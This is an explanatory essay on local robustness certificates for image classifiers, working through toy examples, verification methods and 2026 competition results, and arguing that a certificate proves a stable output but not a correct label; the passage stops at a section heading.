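# What local robustness certificates establish about the correctness of perceptual classifications

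## What does a local robustness certificate say, and how is it computed?

A local robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same output for every input within a small, stated distance of a given input. Most research on these proofs concerns neural networks that classify images. People usually want them for safety, because such networks now handle perception in driverless cars and in software that reads medical scans. Users of these systems care that the label is right. Whether the proof bears on that depends on exactly what it covers.

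A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour image), often scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function f that assigns each such list one label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", from a fixed set. A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network assigns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives most of a large set of examples the same labels that people gave them.

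Verifiers can prove that an ordinary program matches a mathematical definition of what it should compute. Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that no such definition exists for recognising cats, which is why people train a network to do it. For such a network, they can still prove particular desirable properties. Robustness to small changes is the most studied of these, partly because it makes sense for almost any network.

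The other reason is that networks are so bad at it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to the teams of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, who independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip a classifier's output. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In a well-known case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda changed the output to "gibbon". Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks then broke a good share of them. Testing could not establish that a defence was robust, because a different attack might succeed where the tested ones had failed. A proof covers every attack within the stated distance, including those nobody has thought of yet.

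### The ball and the definition

A norm makes "small" precise by assigning a size to each change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. All inputs within distance ε of an input x form a ball centred on x. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes the ball for a two-pixel input as a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞.

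Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the standard definition. A classifier f is locally robust at x, for radius ε and a given norm, if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one x, one ε and one norm. A different image, or a larger radius around the same image, requires a new proof.

In Mangal and colleagues' definition, the right-hand side is f(x), the classifier's own output at the centre. Li and colleagues instead require every input in the ball to receive the centre's true label. The two definitions agree when f classifies the centre correctly. A misclassified image always fails Li and colleagues' test, but it can still meet Mangal and colleagues' definition if the output is stable across the ball. A program can check only Mangal and colleagues' definition on a new image, since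 no one has supplied the true label.

### A classifier with two pixels

Suppose a classifier takes an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and outputs "light" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. At the input (0.9, 0.9) the score is 2.7 + 3.6 − 5 = 1.3, so the output is "light". How much can the pixel values change before the output becomes "dark"?

In the ℓ2 norm, the score falls fastest in the direction opposite the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so moving one unit lowers the score by at most 5, and the radius is 1.3/5 = 0.26. Moving that far in this direction leads to about (0.744, 0.692), where the score is zero. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that the radius for any linear classifier is the absolute score divided by the length of the weight vector.

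In the ℓ∞ norm, both pixels may drop by the full ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The radius is therefore 1.3/7 ≈ 0.19. These calculations prove that a perturbation smaller than the radius for its norm cannot change the output.

The question is the same for a deep network. Li and colleagues treat it as a minimisation problem, in which one finds the smallest lead that the winning score has over any other score anywhere in the ball and certifies robustness if that lead is positive. This is hard because, with ReLUs, the score is no longer a single linear function of the input. Three families of methods address this difficulty.

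### Bound propagation with branch and bound

One small layer is enough to show how this works. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), score = 5h₂ − 6h₁,

with a positive score again meaning "light". At (0.9, 0.9) the score is 1.5. The aim is to certify an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, in which each pixel lies somewhere in [0.8, 1.0].

The crudest method propagates intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2], so h₁ lies in [0, 0.2]. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 lies in [0.1, 0.5], which the ReLU does not change, so h₂ lies in the same interval. The score is therefore at least 5 × 0.1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.7. This bound is correct but useless, since it does not exclude a negative score. It combines the lowest h₂, which requires both pixels to be 0.8, with the highest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 1.0, and no image can meet both requirements.

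A better method tracks how each quantity depends on the pixels. On the interval [−0.2, 0.2], ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.1. Replacing h₁ with this linear upper bound shows that the score is at least 2x₁ + 8x₂ − 8.1, which is smallest when both pixels are 0.8, where it equals −0.1. This is much closer to zero than the previous bound, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

So the method branches. Only h₁ can be either on or off inside this ball, and the verifier treats the two cases apart:

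- Where x₁ ≤ x₂, h₁ is zero and the score is 5(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), which is at least 0.5.
- Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is −x₁ + 11x₂ − 7.5, which is at least −1 + 8.8 − 7.5 = 0.3.

Both numbers are positive and the two cases cover the whole ball, so the output is "light" throughout. If either case had contained a negative score, the search would have found an actual image that flips the output. Branch and bound can be exact because once it has fixed every ReLU as on or off, only linear pieces remain, and each is as easy to check as the two-pixel classifier.

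Each split can double the number of cases, and a realistic network has thousands of undecided ReLUs. Li and colleagues report that the exact problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. Good verifiers are therefore designed mainly to compute tight linear bounds, so that they seldom need to split.

### Lipschitz margins

The second approach bounds how much the network can amplify a change in its input. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves by more than L times the distance its input moves. If the winning score leads by a wide margin and L is small, a small change to the input cannot close the gap.

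An easy upper bound on L is the product of the layers' constants. In the network above, the first layer stretches any change by at most √2, the ReLUs do not stretch it, and the last step stretches it by at most √61. The product is about 11.05, and dividing the score of 1.5 by it gives a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.136. For a network with one score per label, Brau and colleagues give the ℓ2 radius as the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2 · L.

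That radius is larger than the 0.1 certified by branching, but it does not imply the earlier certificate, because the corners of the ℓ∞ ball lie at a Euclidean distance of about 0.141 from the centre, just outside the ℓ2 ball. The guarantee therefore depends on the norm as well as the radius. With many pixels, the corners lie much further out.

The product of constants is exact in the toy network, but in an ordinary deep network it is usually far too large, which shrinks the radius to almost nothing. To avoid this, researchers build layers that cannot amplify changes in their input, which guarantees that L is at most 1, and then train the network to produce wide margins. With such a network, a single run is enough to certify a prediction, because the formula needs only the scores from that run.

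### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g without access to the network's internals. Given an input x, g outputs the label that f is most likely to give when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Running f repeatedly on x, with new noise each time, gives an estimate of this label.

Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same output for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

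R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two terms are 2.326 and −2.326, and R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The proof uses the worst f consistent with the known probabilities. Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. With two labels, the shift does most damage if the boundary of f is flat and perpendicular to the shift, with 1% of the cloud initially beyond it. A shift of size d then lowers the probability of the top label from Φ(2.326) to Φ(2.326 − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is below 2.326σ, which is again 1.16. If g keeps its label for this worst f, it also keeps it for the actual f. Since the actual f could be this worst case, no larger radius follows from the probabilities alone.

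Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel value to change from black to white, or a thousand pixel values to change by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual method, which runs f on 100,000 noisy copies of the input, counts how many get the top label, and computes a lower limit for p_A that exceeds the true value at most 0.1% of the time. If the limit is above one half, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹ of that limit. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The sample size also caps the radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, because the limit is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

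### What a yes and a no are worth

A certifier is a program that issues certificates. Mangal and colleagues call it sound if it never certifies an input at which f is not locally robust, so a certificate from a sound certifier proves local robustness at that input. A sound certifier is also complete if, whenever it declines to certify an input, the ball around that input contains a counterexample. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it has time to finish. Interval bounds and Lipschitz margins are sound but incomplete, so a refusal may mean only that the bound was loose, as the bound of −0.7 was above.

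Smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic because the procedure relies on random sampling. If g is not robust at an input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying that input. The 0.1% does not measure how likely the label is to be wrong, or what fraction of the images in the ball g classifies differently. The certificate applies to g, but not to the base classifier f run once without noise.

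People use "certified" to describe work at three stages of a classifier's life, which Mangal and colleagues distinguish. During training, developers can minimise a bound on the worst error within each ball, which makes later proofs more likely to succeed but does not certify any future input. Before deployment, they can run a certifier on a set of labelled test images, usually reporting the share that are both correctly classified and certified. In use, the system can run the certifier on each incoming image and abstain when the check fails.

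Only a check run while the system is in use can prove something about the image the system is acting on, and computing time per image determines which methods are feasible for such checks. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run per image, while smoothing with the recipe above needs 100,000. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate smoothing on 1% of the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Complete verification can take seconds or many minutes per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

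### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The best record of the state of the art is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. The organisers ran thirteen tools on rented machines of equal cost. The benchmarks comprised 553 networks and 3,618 instances, where an instance is one network, one property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Some benchmarks concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids or sentence classification rather than images, and sentence classification alone supplies 1,080 instances.

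α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first, as its method would suggest: it computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes their slopes, and branches where the bounds fall short. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Close behind was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

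One image benchmark uses VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, most of them in under half a minute and the three slowest in 17 to 19 minutes each. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had been shown to scale beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. But the VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, so the size of the network is a poor guide to how hard each proof was.

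The other benchmark uses vision transformers, which are built on the attention mechanism also used in language models. Its makers deliberately kept the networks small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The ball is ℓ∞ with ε = 1/255, so each pixel value can change by at most one brightness level. The makers removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample and images that a simple method could already verify, then kept 100 per network.

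| Tool | Main-track score (of 2,400) | Vision transformers, proofs reported (of 200) | VGG-16, proofs reported (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 123 | 18 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 111 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 70 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 63 | 15 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 200 | 0 |

On the transformer benchmark in the last row, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances in about a second each, including dozens that no other tool solved. The competition counts a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's makers warn that it may be unable to expose an unsound verifier, because they filtered out most images with counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere in the main track for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. This doesn't show that its transformer proofs are wrong,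 but 123 is the safer figure for how many of these instances current tools can solve.

Even that figure comes from two transformers with modest accuracy, which correctly label 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered test images. Networks trained to be easy to certify can also be hard to verify. Running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, left 2,994 undecided.

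A faster verifier would leave fewer of those cases undecided, but it would not change what a proof establishes. Every method here works from a network's weights or outputs, the pixel values of one image, a norm and a radius. Brau and colleagues state that the result shows a prediction to be stable but leaves open whether it is correct. The radius of 0.26 for the two-pixel classifier came from two weights, a constant and two pixel values, so it would be the same whether the surface in front of the camera was light or dark.

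## Does a certificate show that the label is right?

Write t(x) for the true label of an input x, meaning the label it ought to receive. Three premises together imply that a classifier f is right everywhere in the ball around x:

- correct centre: f(x) = t(x);
- label constancy: t(x′) = t(x) for every x′ in the ball;
- local robustness: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball.

If all three premises hold, then f(x′) = f(x) = t(x) = t(x′) for every x′ in the ball. f(x′) can differ from t(x′) if any one of them fails. A certificate proves local robustness but does not support the other two premises.

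The network in the panda and "gibbon" example is not locally robust. It labels the original image correctly but labels a nearby image "gibbon", even though people see a panda in every image within the tiny ball around the original.

The small ReLU network from the earlier example shows how label constancy can fail. Its certificate guarantees the output "light" everywhere within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 around (0.9, 0.9). If an image really counts as light only when its average brightness is above 0.85, the network is right at the centre but wrong at (0.8, 0.8), a corner of the ball. Because the certificate guarantees the output "light" at that corner too, it proves that the network makes a mistake there.

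Suppose the label should describe the surface in front of the camera, and a floodlight makes a dark surface look bright, producing the image (0.9, 0.9). Throughout the ball, the true label is "dark" but the classifier outputs "light", so the certificate is valid and every output it covers is wrong.

When label constancy and local robustness both hold, f is right on the whole ball if it is right at the centre, and wrong on the whole ball otherwise. A certified error is a wrong classification with a valid certificate.

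### A classifier with a certificate for every input

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem that a certificate of size ε at an input may belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so its existence does not by itself show whether someone has attacked the input. The paper's example is a classifier that ignores the image and picks its label at random, giving one label, say "cat", a probability of 0.75 for every image.

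Randomized smoothing gives this classifier a certificate everywhere. Noise in the image makes no difference to it, so p_A is 0.75 and the other labels share the remaining 0.25. With σ = 0.5, the radius is

R = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) = 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674) ≈ 0.34.

Estimating p_A from 100,000 samples lowers the certified radius only slightly, from 0.34 to about 0.33. That is more than twice 36/255, or 0.14, the ℓ2 radius at which Mangal and colleagues compare the best published results. The smoothed classifier answers "cat" for cats, lorries and blank walls, and each answer gets a certificate of this radius. Even 0.34 is an underestimate, because no change to the input, however large, alters the output. A deterministic network that always answers "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so its certificates cover every radius.

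On a test set with ten equally common labels, this classifier is right on a tenth of the images and has a certificate on all of them, so its certified accuracy is 10%. Any benchmark would reveal the errors by comparing the classifier's outputs with the labels people gave the test images, and that comparison doesn't use the certificates.

Cullen and colleagues concede that the point may look obvious, but they make it because researchers often describe the radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description assumes that the centre is clean and correctly classified. The certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different output. If the centre is itself a successful attack, f may classify that nearest input correctly.

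A single example is enough to prove the theorem, because the theorem is only about what is possible. We can't tell from the example how often real networks produce certified errors, so certificates might still be statistical evidence of correctness. Cullen and colleagues allow that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they usually lie close to a boundary, but they regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support.

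### Swapping two labels

Nobody would deploy a classifier that always answers "cat". The same conclusion holds, however, for the best classifier anyone has built.

If a network classifies CIFAR-10 pictures well and we swap the words "cat" and "dog" in the list of names for its ten scores, all its certificates remain valid. The score margins, the bounds over the ball and the smoothing counts do not change. If π is the swap, then π(f(x′)) = π(f(x)) exactly when f(x′) = f(x).

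However, the network now labels every cat it used to recognise as a "dog". If all ten names are shifted one place along the list, a classifier that was right on 90% of images can be right on at most 10%, but it keeps every certificate it had.

A certificate alone therefore cannot show that a label is correct. If it could, the same argument would apply to both the original network and the swapped one, and would prove that "cat" and "dog" are both correct labels for the same picture of a cat. The certificate depends on where the boundaries between output regions lie, not on the regions' names. Only labelled examples, or some other contact with cats and dogs, can connect a region with its name.

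### Stable output and recorded label

Papers on verification easily conflate the two definitions of local robustness, one based on the classifier's own output and the other on a recorded label. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) contains both within a few lines. It calls local robustness a "key correctness property" and explains that a small change to the input must not change the assigned class. It then formally defines the property as a pair (I, K), where I is a region of inputs and K is a label. A network satisfies the property if K has the highest score everywhere in I.

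The formal version requires the network's scores to favor K, the label supplied by the person who runs the verifier. The verifier doesn't check whether K is the right label for the picture. Suppose an annotator labeled a picture of a truck "ship". If the network has learned the same mistake, the verifier may well prove "ship" for the whole ball, and the result counts as a success, while a network that correctly answers "truck" fails the check.

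Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, recommend defining robustness by the network's own output rather than the recorded label. Their reason is that developers often add a training penalty for violating the robustness property. If that property mentions the recorded label, the penalty also applies to a network that is stable but wrong, so a term meant to measure only robustness also measures accuracy.

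In their own tests, a stability property was proved far more often than a label property. They trained two small networks, one on pictures of clothing and one on traffic signs, to limit how fast the scores can change. A verifier proved that the scores stayed within a fixed distance of their values at the centre for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the signs. It proved that the recorded label kept the top score for only 34% and 4.5%. The difference is not a count of certified errors, because a label can flip when two scores are nearly equal and neither moves much. But it would still be a serious mistake to read the 97% as a measure of how often traffic signs were classified correctly.

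Work closer to engineering practice distinguishes robustness from correctness. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) holds that robustness evidence cannot directly support a claim of reliability unless the evaluation uses the true label, and it uses the term "astuteness" for robustness to that label. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) covers networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It certifies how many pixels stay correctly labelled on annotated test images, but on new images, which have no annotations, it certifies only how many pixels keep the label the network gave them. Brau and colleagues say that certifying correctness would require the true label to be available when the model runs, and that no current method comes close to this.

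### What a check on a received image guarantees

Certificates are still useful on unlabelled images. Suppose a system in use receives an image z that an attacker may have altered. Let x be the clean image, and assume the attacker could move it by at most ε, so that ‖x − z‖ ≤ ε. If f has a certificate at z for radius ε, then f gives the same label to every image within ε of z. This includes x, so f(x) = f(z).

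Mangal and colleagues prove this for classifiers that abstain when the check fails. The system never needs to see the original image x. If an attacker alters an image within the budget to change its label from "stop sign" to "speed limit", and the system accepts the altered image, the attack has failed, whatever method the attacker used. An attack can still make the system abstain, which may also be harmful.

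Mangal and colleagues conclude that an image which passes the check is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues maintain that a certificate does not reveal whether an input has been attacked. These claims seem to conflict because of how the terms are defined. In the theorem, an adversarial example is an image within ε of its original that f labels differently from the original. An altered image therefore does not count if the alteration left the output unchanged or moved the image further than ε.

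An attacker with a larger budget can change the output of the two-pixel linear classifier and still get a certificate. The classifier's output at (0.9, 0.9) is "light". Moving this image an ℓ2 distance of 0.6 in the direction in which the score falls fastest gives (0.54, 0.42). The score there is −1.7, so the output is "dark", with a certified radius of 1.7/5 = 0.34. A system that requires a radius of 0.3 accepts the altered image. The theorem still holds, because the guarantee covers only originals within 0.3 and the clean image is 0.6 away. But the system cannot measure the distance to the clean image, so it has to assume that the attacker's budget is at most 0.3.

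Even when the budget assumption is true, the certificate guarantees only that the perturbation did not change the label. Albarghouthi presents a similar check for making sure that an image f classifies as a dog was not designed to fool it. The check is to prove that f also classifies every slightly brighter or darker version of the image as a dog. If the image is a slightly brightened copy of some original, the proof shows that f classifies the original as a dog too. But the original may be a picture of a wolf that f always misclassifies as a dog, in which case the check passes even though the label is wrong.

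*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the slow proof of robustness with a fast approximate test, tuned on a set of calibration images. On average, at most a chosen fraction α of received inputs pass the test even though an attacker has flipped the classifier's label for them. This bound requires the clean images behind those inputs to come from the same source as the calibration images, and it may not hold for a particular class or image. Because the calibration images are unlabeled, the method can limit how often flipped labels pass the test, but not how often labels are wrong.

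### Right without tracking

If all three premises hold, f gives the correct label at every point of the ball, but it may do so because of something other than the property that the label names. An output tracks a property if it would change when the property changed and stay the same otherwise. A stopped clock sometimes shows the correct time but doesn't track it, because its hands stay in the same place as the time changes.

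Mangal and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment by their co-author Klas Leino. Two classifiers correctly label a photograph of a dog. One relies on the dog, and the other relies on a tennis ball in the picture, because dogs and tennis balls often appeared together in training. The second classifier labels a picture of a cat with a tennis ball "dog". Mangal and colleagues call a classifier conceptually sound if it relies on features that people recognise as appropriate for the label, so the second classifier is not conceptually sound.

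Such a classifier can be extremely robust. Suppose it averages the yellow-green intensity over the patch where the ball lies, and answers "dog" if the average is above 0.5. In the photograph of the dog, the average is 0.8. An attacker who may change each pixel value by ε can change the average by at most ε, so the certificate has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels out of 255. Researchers who train robust ImageNet classifiers commonly aim for 4 levels. The label is right and the certified radius is very large, but the classifier used only the color of the ball's patch and no features of the dog.

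If the true label is constant in the ball, the ball contains no image without the dog, so a proof about the ball cannot show what f would do with such an image, however good the verifier is. For tracking, a certificate can show at most that the output stays the same while the property does, and only for small changes to the pixels.

Real networks use cues of this kind. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", and trained networks on backgrounds with the objects removed. These networks labelled about 40 to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The team also pasted objects onto other backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network output the background's class instead of the object's. More accurate networks tended to depend on backgrounds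 less.

Newer models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them into scenes that matched them to varying degrees. Across 35 models, accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 percentage points lower in the worst-matched scenes than in the best-matched ones. When the researchers painted the object out entirely, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, out of a thousand classes. The object remained the main source of evidence, since putting it on a plain background lowered accuracy by only 12 to 16 points. Backgrounds are legitimate evidence up to a point, and people use them too, but they become a problem when they outweigh a plainly visible object.

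The evidence that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture is weaker than often thought. In a well-known experiment, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that convolutional networks (the standard design at the time) tended to follow the texture while people followed the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, and that participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes. They instead removed one kind of cue at a time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Twenty human participants kept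 76% on the shuffled images, and two networks with modern training kept 62% and 65%. This suggests that the older networks relied on different features from people, but that texture was not the main one.

Models that answer questions about images can also stay accurate when much of the image data is missing. In *Seeing without Looking*, Sun (2026) randomly deleted a substantial part of the data on a benchmark that checks whether models report objects that aren't there, and overall accuracy often changed little. This is weak evidence against tracking, because images are redundant and a coarse impression may be enough to answer many of the questions. But a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that the model used the details of the image.

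### Does robustness lead to sounder features?

Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness is at least necessary for conceptual soundness. An adversarial perturbation changes the output even though it is meaningless to a person, so the network must be responding to something that has no proper bearing on the label. This argument holds as long as the true label is constant in the ball. In that case, one panda image whose classification changes under such a perturbation is enough to prove that the output does not track pandas. A certificate is much less informative, because it excludes only this kind of failure around one image, and even the tennis-ball classifier easily meets the necessary condition.

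A more ambitious reply is that robust networks do use features closer to human ones, even though the certificates don't guarantee it. Much of the support comes from saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. For ordinary networks these maps look like noise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found that the maps of more robust networks show the structures of the photographed object. Serrurier (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, similarly found that the maps of networks that are certifiable by design concentrate on the essential parts of the image and agree unusually well with human explanations on ImageNet. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports that networks of this type, built to resist attacks, are aligned with human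 attention.

Serrurier's result matters most here because it concerns networks whose certificates can be computed with little computation. Still, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about the human alignment of robust models rest mostly on visualisations. A saliency map centred on a dog shows where small changes would affect the score most, but not what the network would output if a cat replaced the dog.

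Some evidence goes beyond pictures of gradients. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) summarise several studies in which researchers optimised images to steer networks trained on images that an attack had altered (adversarial training). The optimised images also influenced human judgements and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. Reznik and colleagues point out that a partial overlap between the networks and primate vision would be enough to produce these effects.

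In their own experiment, they tested categories directly. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which four robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, such as one that one classifier confidently labels "lion" and another "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements for each of 1,008 pictures. Each classifier matched the human choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

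The first figure, the average over all four classifiers, had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always choose opposite labels and so exactly one of them matches each human answer. The more informative results are that no classifier did clearly better than the others, and that people mostly agreed about pictures on which one of the classifiers was confidently wrong. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures are artificial and were chosen to be difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. But these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that robust training gives a network human categories.

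Robust training can even increase the use of shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. They show that training against attacks of size ε adds a penalty that grows with ε times a norm of the weights. This norm is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ attacks.

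Suppose an object feature and a background feature carry exactly the same signal in training. The model can put weight 1 on the object, or ½ on each. Under ℓ2 attacks, the penalty is proportional to 1 in the first case and to √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71 in the second, so training favours using the background as well. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty is proportional to 1 in both cases, so training favours neither. But if the background feature varies over a range three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on the background alone gives the same predictions with a third of the penalty. A large, high-contrast cue is hard to disturb, which is also why the tennis ball had such a wide radius.

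Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained networks, ten for the ℓ2 norm and ten for the ℓ∞ norm. They measured how much accuracy each lost when an object's background came from a random class instead of its own. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more than the corresponding ordinary network. The most heavily trained ℓ2 version of ResNet-50 had a relative loss of 18.9%, against 9.7% for the ordinary one. Five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more, so there was no clear effect for that norm. They also tinted the CIFAR-10 images so that the tint helped to predict the class. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the network remained under attack, as long as the test images had the same tint, so in this case relying on the shortcut made the network more robust.

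*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its adversarially trained network grouped images mainly by scene context, and it classified images by shape far less than people do when shape and texture conflicted. The shape result deserves less weight than the background experiments because it comes from one network and the kind of test that Burgert and colleagues criticise.

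The difference between the norms matters for certificates because randomized smoothing and most Lipschitz methods certify ℓ2 balls, and reliance on backgrounds grew most consistently under ℓ2 training. However, Moayeri and colleagues studied adversarial training, and networks built for certification may behave differently. Serrurier's saliency maps give some reason to hope so. Finding out would require running Bersch and colleagues' test on certifiable networks, and also replacing the object while keeping the background unchanged.

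## Does the true label stay the same throughout the ball?

If a ball contains two images with different true labels, a classifier with a certificate for that ball is wrong about at least one of them, whatever features it uses. Showing that the true label stays the same throughout the ball therefore requires separate evidence. In the experiments described here, an image's true label is the one people give when they look at it, unless otherwise stated.

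Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a name to the images that break the premise. Let x be an image that f classifies correctly. An invariance adversarial example is an image x\* such that

- ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε;
- f(x\*) = f(x);
- t(x\*) ≠ t(x), where t(x\*) is still a label on the list.

The last condition excludes images that have merely become unrecognisable. An ordinary adversarial example, like the panda labelled "gibbon", is the reverse case, because the output changes while the true label stays the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in an earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, that a classifier which always gives the same answer has no ordinary adversarial examples but is as exposed as possible to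 the other kind.

A certificate makes the attacker's job easier here. Because it guarantees that f(x\*) = f(x) for every x\* in the ball, the attacker only has to find an image in the ball that people would label differently, which requires no access to the classifier.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large perturbations.

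Their automated method starts from a test image, say a 3, and takes training images of a different digit. It rotates these by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and shears and resizes them, since none of this should change which digit a person sees. It then picks the transformed image closest to the 3 and moves each pixel of the 3 towards it by at most ε. The team made 100 images this way for each radius. One author also edited 50 randomly chosen test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

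Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. At ε = 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At ε = 0.4, 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of the manual ones succeeded. Carelessness cannot explain these figures, because all participants gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

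The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the result depends on the search method. The automated method missed most of the label changes that a person could make by editing images at the same radius. Manual editing may also miss some, so even the manual figures are only lower bounds on how often the ball contains a different digit.

The team then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% on the MNIST test images at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated images, the network gave the original digit 96% of the time. It agreed much less often with the people who had looked at the altered images; the introduction of the team's paper gives the rate as 60%, and the results section gives 63%. On the manual images it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

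### Why the certificate was valid and the label wrong

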